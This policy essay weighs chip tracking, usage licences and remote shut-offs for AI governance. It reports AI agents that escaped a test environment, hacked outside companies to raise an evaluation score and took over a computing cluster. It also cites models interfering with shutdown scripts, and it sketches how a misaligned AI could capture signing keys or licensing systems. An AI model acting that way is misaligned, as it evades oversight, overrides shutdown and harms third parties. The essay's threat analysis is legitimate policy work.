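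Having fewer capable developers should reduce the chance that one of them recklessly causes a disaster, but the size of the reduction depends on which developers pose the risk. Suppose five leading laboratories and 15 followers each had an independent 2 percent chance a year of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a year would be 33 percent, and removing the followers would cut it to 10 percent. If the followers' weaker systems carried a risk of only 0.1 percent each, removing them would cut the total from 11 percent to 10 percent. Nobody has measured these risks, so estimates of the benefit rest on argument alone.

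The best-known warning so far came from a leading AI developer. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, revealed that its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had escaped a locked test environment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents then hacked into at least two other companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. The Institute for Progress notes that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Britain's AI Security Institute have since reported similar but less complex incidents. Export enforcement would not have prevented any of these incidents. Secretive developers may have had others that they did not disclose.

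The barrier also falls over time, because better algorithms reach the same result with less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, the 43,000-chip run would take about 1,350 chips after five years. Sastry and colleagues reply that the strongest models will need ever more computing, so only a few developers will be able to build them. That helps if the danger comes from whichever model is currently the strongest, but not if it comes from a fixed ability, such as designing a virus, that takes less computing each year.

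A chip register could not realistically prevent work that already needs very few chips. Training AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations, or about 43 H100s running for 90 days on the same assumptions. Researchers also removed the safety training from a model Meta had published, using one GPU and $200.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want chip tracking mainly to keep large numbers of chips from terrorists and small pariah states. They would also add safeguards inside AI companies and better protection against the theft of trained models. Between great powers, they rely instead on the threat that each would sabotage the other's most dangerous AI projects.

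### Checking a mutual slowdown

A second hope is that knowing where chips are would let rival countries slow AI development together. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter warning that AI may soon automate AI research and outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It had 1,224 signatures a day later, according to thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reprints it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing AI development, but they did not ask for a slowdown now. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

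The usual objection is that a pause would hand China an advantage, and some experts answer that a deal like those on nuclear weapons could bind both sides, Fortune (2026) reports. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out such a deal, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs and track AI chips to verify the caps. ("Superintelligence" here means AI far better than people at nearly everything.)

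Inspectors would add up the chips that factories had made, subtract those they could find at declared sites and look for the rest. Location checks could confirm much of the declared stock, but the count would have to be very accurate. Epoch's estimates imply that the world had roughly 22 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, so the 43,000 needed for one hidden run would be 0.2 percent of the total. At an ordinary hardware failure rate of 0.45 percent a year, about 99,000 would break each year. A government could therefore pass off enough chips for two hidden runs as broken, unless inspectors insisted on seeing the broken chips.

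Inspectors would want to know what the chips that do reply are doing. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists claims that a deal might need to check, such as that chips are running finished models rather than training new ones, that the model in use has passed certain tests, or that training follows agreed code and data. Location data can't confirm any of these. Even a rule that allowed only inference could leave a large gap, since AI agents do research through inference.

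The Chip Security Act would also give Washington information about American chips abroad, but it would give China none about data centres in Texas, and it would give neither government any about Huawei's chips. Rehman wants the Act's optional register of chips to be compulsory, partly because the records could help to verify a later treaty. The records would be a useful start on counting chips, but the Chinese government might not trust a list that the Commerce Department had compiled to enforce export controls against China. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would keep export controls out of the two countries' AI talks and limit the talks to exchanging technical good practice.

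Several proposals don't rely on chip features. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the US and China should place inspectors inside each other's AI companies, with access to work logs, internal messages and data centres. Chipmakers' production and sales records, satellite images and electricity use would help expose hidden sites. The article points out that a government could cheat chip-based monitoring by extracting keys, whereas inspectors counted American and Russian nuclear warheads by hand for more than two decades.

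Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests an even coarser limit on how many gigawatts of new data centres each country may build. An H100 chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so a one-gigawatt site could power about 700,000 of them and would be hard to hide. According to openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that location tracking could help if governments ever needed to recall chips, but that stopping their production would be more robust.

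Chip features become more useful if governments refuse to let inspectors in. AI Frontiers accepts that inspectors would see trade secrets but argues that rival states can steal most of those anyway. A government that disagreed would want a way to prove its claims while revealing less. The Institute for Progress recommends developing such technology now, through a consortium of government and industry that would build test sites and a fully verifiable data centre. The United Nations (2025) also lists protection for whistleblowers, who might know about a hidden project that instruments had missed.

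The warhead inspections are evidence that rivals can verify limits on dangerous technology. No two governments have tried this with AI, so the claim that any of these methods would work there is still untested.

### One hand on every switch

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation, that advanced AI could let a small group seize power even in an established democracy. People who attempt a coup have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse. AI systems that did the same work and obeyed one leader would remove that obstacle. The plotters might also build secret loyalties into systems that other people rely on, or keep the strongest AI for themselves.

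None of this requires an off-switch in chips, but an off-switch would make it easier. If courts, newspapers, rival companies and opposition politicians all had capable AI systems, a faction would face opponents with similar tools. But if the faction controlled the licences, it could let its opponents' lapse and keep renewing its own. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that a state with sole control of superintelligence might use AI surveillance to make a totalitarian regime unshakable, and Sastry and colleagues count the centralisation of power among the main risks of controlling computing.

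The safety case and this objection both depend on the premise that no one can do much with AI without chips. If a licence requirement can stop a reckless laboratory, it should work equally well against a government's critics.

One reply is that a switch could also stop a coup. If a company's leaders used its AI systems to seize power, a government able to shut down the company's chips could resist peacefully. This argument holds only if the company is the threat and the government is lawful. Requiring several countries to sign, as in the three-of-five scheme, would make it harder for a government to use the switch either to stop a coup or to carry one out.

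The Act would add little to the danger of a coup inside the United States, because it neither requires an off-switch nor covers chips there. The US government has used export licences and sanctions as leverage abroad, which is evidence that officials use such powers when they have them. But the inference that they would also use them to seize power at home rests on argument alone, as does the claim that AI systems will be able to replace the people a coup needs.

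The two risks also overlap. If someone let AI systems carry out a takeover, few people would be left to check those systems, so one with its own aims would have an unusually good chance of keeping the power for itself.

### Three ways to lose control

How much each feature helps depends on how control is lost. The table assumes that the chips involved have the feature and that licences last 30 days.

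| Feature | A dangerous system emerges within days in one US laboratory | Control slips away over years across many firms | Several states race to build stronger AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Reports the chips where they should be | Shows where computing power is growing, but not how firms use it | Helps to find smuggled American chips, but not Chinese-made ones |
| Geofencing | Does nothing, since the chips are in a permitted place | Does nothing | Makes smuggled chips useless to a rival until someone breaks the lock |
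| Usage licence | Stops the chips gradually, over as much as a month | Lets a regulator attach conditions or reduce capacity in steps | Stops smuggled chips, and puts lawful buyers under the signer's control |
| Remote disabling | Can stop the chips in seconds if the command gets through | Offers no obvious moment to use it | Affects mainly lawful buyers who leave their chips online |

Suppose a new system at one laboratory turns out to be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers didn't intend, and starts working around their controls within days. The Act would not cover the laboratory's chips, and even if they all had 30-day licences, those would expire too slowly to help.

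A stop command would be fast enough, but the sender would have to know about the danger, and the laboratory's staff, who can cut the power without any special chip, would normally know first. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily paused training of their new models after the incidents of July 2026, and largely resumed it once they had strengthened their safeguards. An outside switch would matter if managers refused to stop, or if the system had already taken over the equipment staff would use to stop it.

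Remote disabling might still come too late to stop a finished model. If the model consisted of a trillion numbers of one byte each, a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it elsewhere in about 13 minutes. Disabling the laboratory's chips would not stop the copy from running, and it might need far fewer chips to run than the original took to train.

A licence could probably do more before a run starts, by withholding permission until the developer passes safety tests. But regulators would need to recognise a dangerous run in advance, and the Institute for Progress concludes that the risks of automated AI research are still poorly understood. Such a licence would also have to cover chips inside the United States. That extension would make the lock most useful for safety but also most dangerous, because a domestic faction plotting to seize power would want it too.

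In the second scenario, many firms and public offices hand one decision after another to AI systems over years, each for a sensible reason, until nobody understands the whole well enough to correct it. There is no dramatic event, and no particular chip to find or run to stop.

Licences fit this case better than the other features, because a regulator could make renewal depend on audits or, as the July 2026 paper on throttling proposes, gradually slow chips. But the chip could not distinguish an AI system drafting a letter from one running a company.

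A government would also become less willing to use a remote off switch as people came to depend on the chips. It might be willing to stop a tenth of its country's chips while they were mostly used to write advertising, but quite unwilling once they were used to schedule surgeries and pay wages. If it waited for clear evidence of harm, it might be too afraid of the disruption to use the switch, even if the switch still worked.

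The Institute for Progress suggests a form of pacing in which policy would encourage companies to move chips from automated AI research into safety work or wider use of existing models once that research passed a set level of risk. This seems sensible against a sudden jump in ability, but in the gradual scenario people lose control through wider use of AI. Nobody has evidence yet on which danger is greater.

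**Several states, racing.** In a race, location checks and licences would help mainly by slowing countries that depend on smuggled American chips. Anthropic, which supports export controls, argues that democracies must lead in AI and that the controls have helped to protect their lead in computing power. (The company also benefits if its Chinese competitors have fewer chips.)

Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power. If the total doubled every year, losing all of them would have set China back by roughly seven months. New features would have a smaller effect because they would not affect the chips already in China.

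Seven months could be valuable if the leading country used them for safety work. The Institute for Progress recommends extending the American lead partly to gain time for managing the risks. But the letter's signatories say companies face intense pressure not to slow down on their own, and American laboratories compete with each other as well as with China. So the controls might gain time that nobody used for safety. Whether a lead makes a country more careful is again a matter of argument.

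A remote shut-off would be least effective against China, the most important rival. China is already replacing American chips and is unlikely to run its most sensitive projects on chips that Washington could disable. The shut-off would mostly affect countries such as Malaysia, which are not close to building the strongest systems.

Such controls could also make the AI race more dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes how a state that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage may attack before that happens, through sabotage or even strikes on data centres. A state that still depended on American chips might do the same if it expected Washington to switch them off. Knowing the location of every large data centre could reassure both sides that neither was hiding anything, but it would also give each a list of targets. One argument for remote shutdown over bombing is that it would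 kill nobody directly.

### Could an AI system turn the switch to its own use?

Sastry and colleagues warn that malicious people, "or even misaligned autonomous AI systems", could manipulate a remote shut-off to disable computing infrastructure. A capable system might try to keep its own licences renewed or to shut off its opponents' chips. It might also disable the licensing office so that honest owners' licences expired.

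The July 2026 incident is the most relevant evidence. According to the Institute for Progress, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of their test environment, take over one of the company's computing clusters and attack outside services. AI systems can therefore break into the real networks of technically capable companies, and a licensing office or a group of landmark servers would rely on similar networks.

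The incident doesn't show that an AI system can forge a digital signature, which is far harder. The more likely weak points are the computer that holds the secret key and the people who approve the key's use. Chip licences of this kind don't exist, so no AI system has attacked one.

In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that several AI models sometimes interfered with a shutdown script during simple tests, in some runs despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The models could access the script, whereas a lock built into the chip would be much harder for them to reach, provided the key was kept elsewhere.

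A government could protect the signing key by keeping it on a computer with no network connection and requiring several people to be present to use it, as is done with the root key of the internet's domain name system. That works for signing a few documents a year. But a stop command that had to reach a dangerous system within minutes would need a key that someone could use at once, and an AI system could most easily reach a key kept on a connected computer.

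Licences can wait longer, but renewing them for 22 million chips every 30 days would take more than eight signatures a second, day and night. People could approve renewals in batches, but they would rely on software, perhaps an AI system, to show them what was in each batch.
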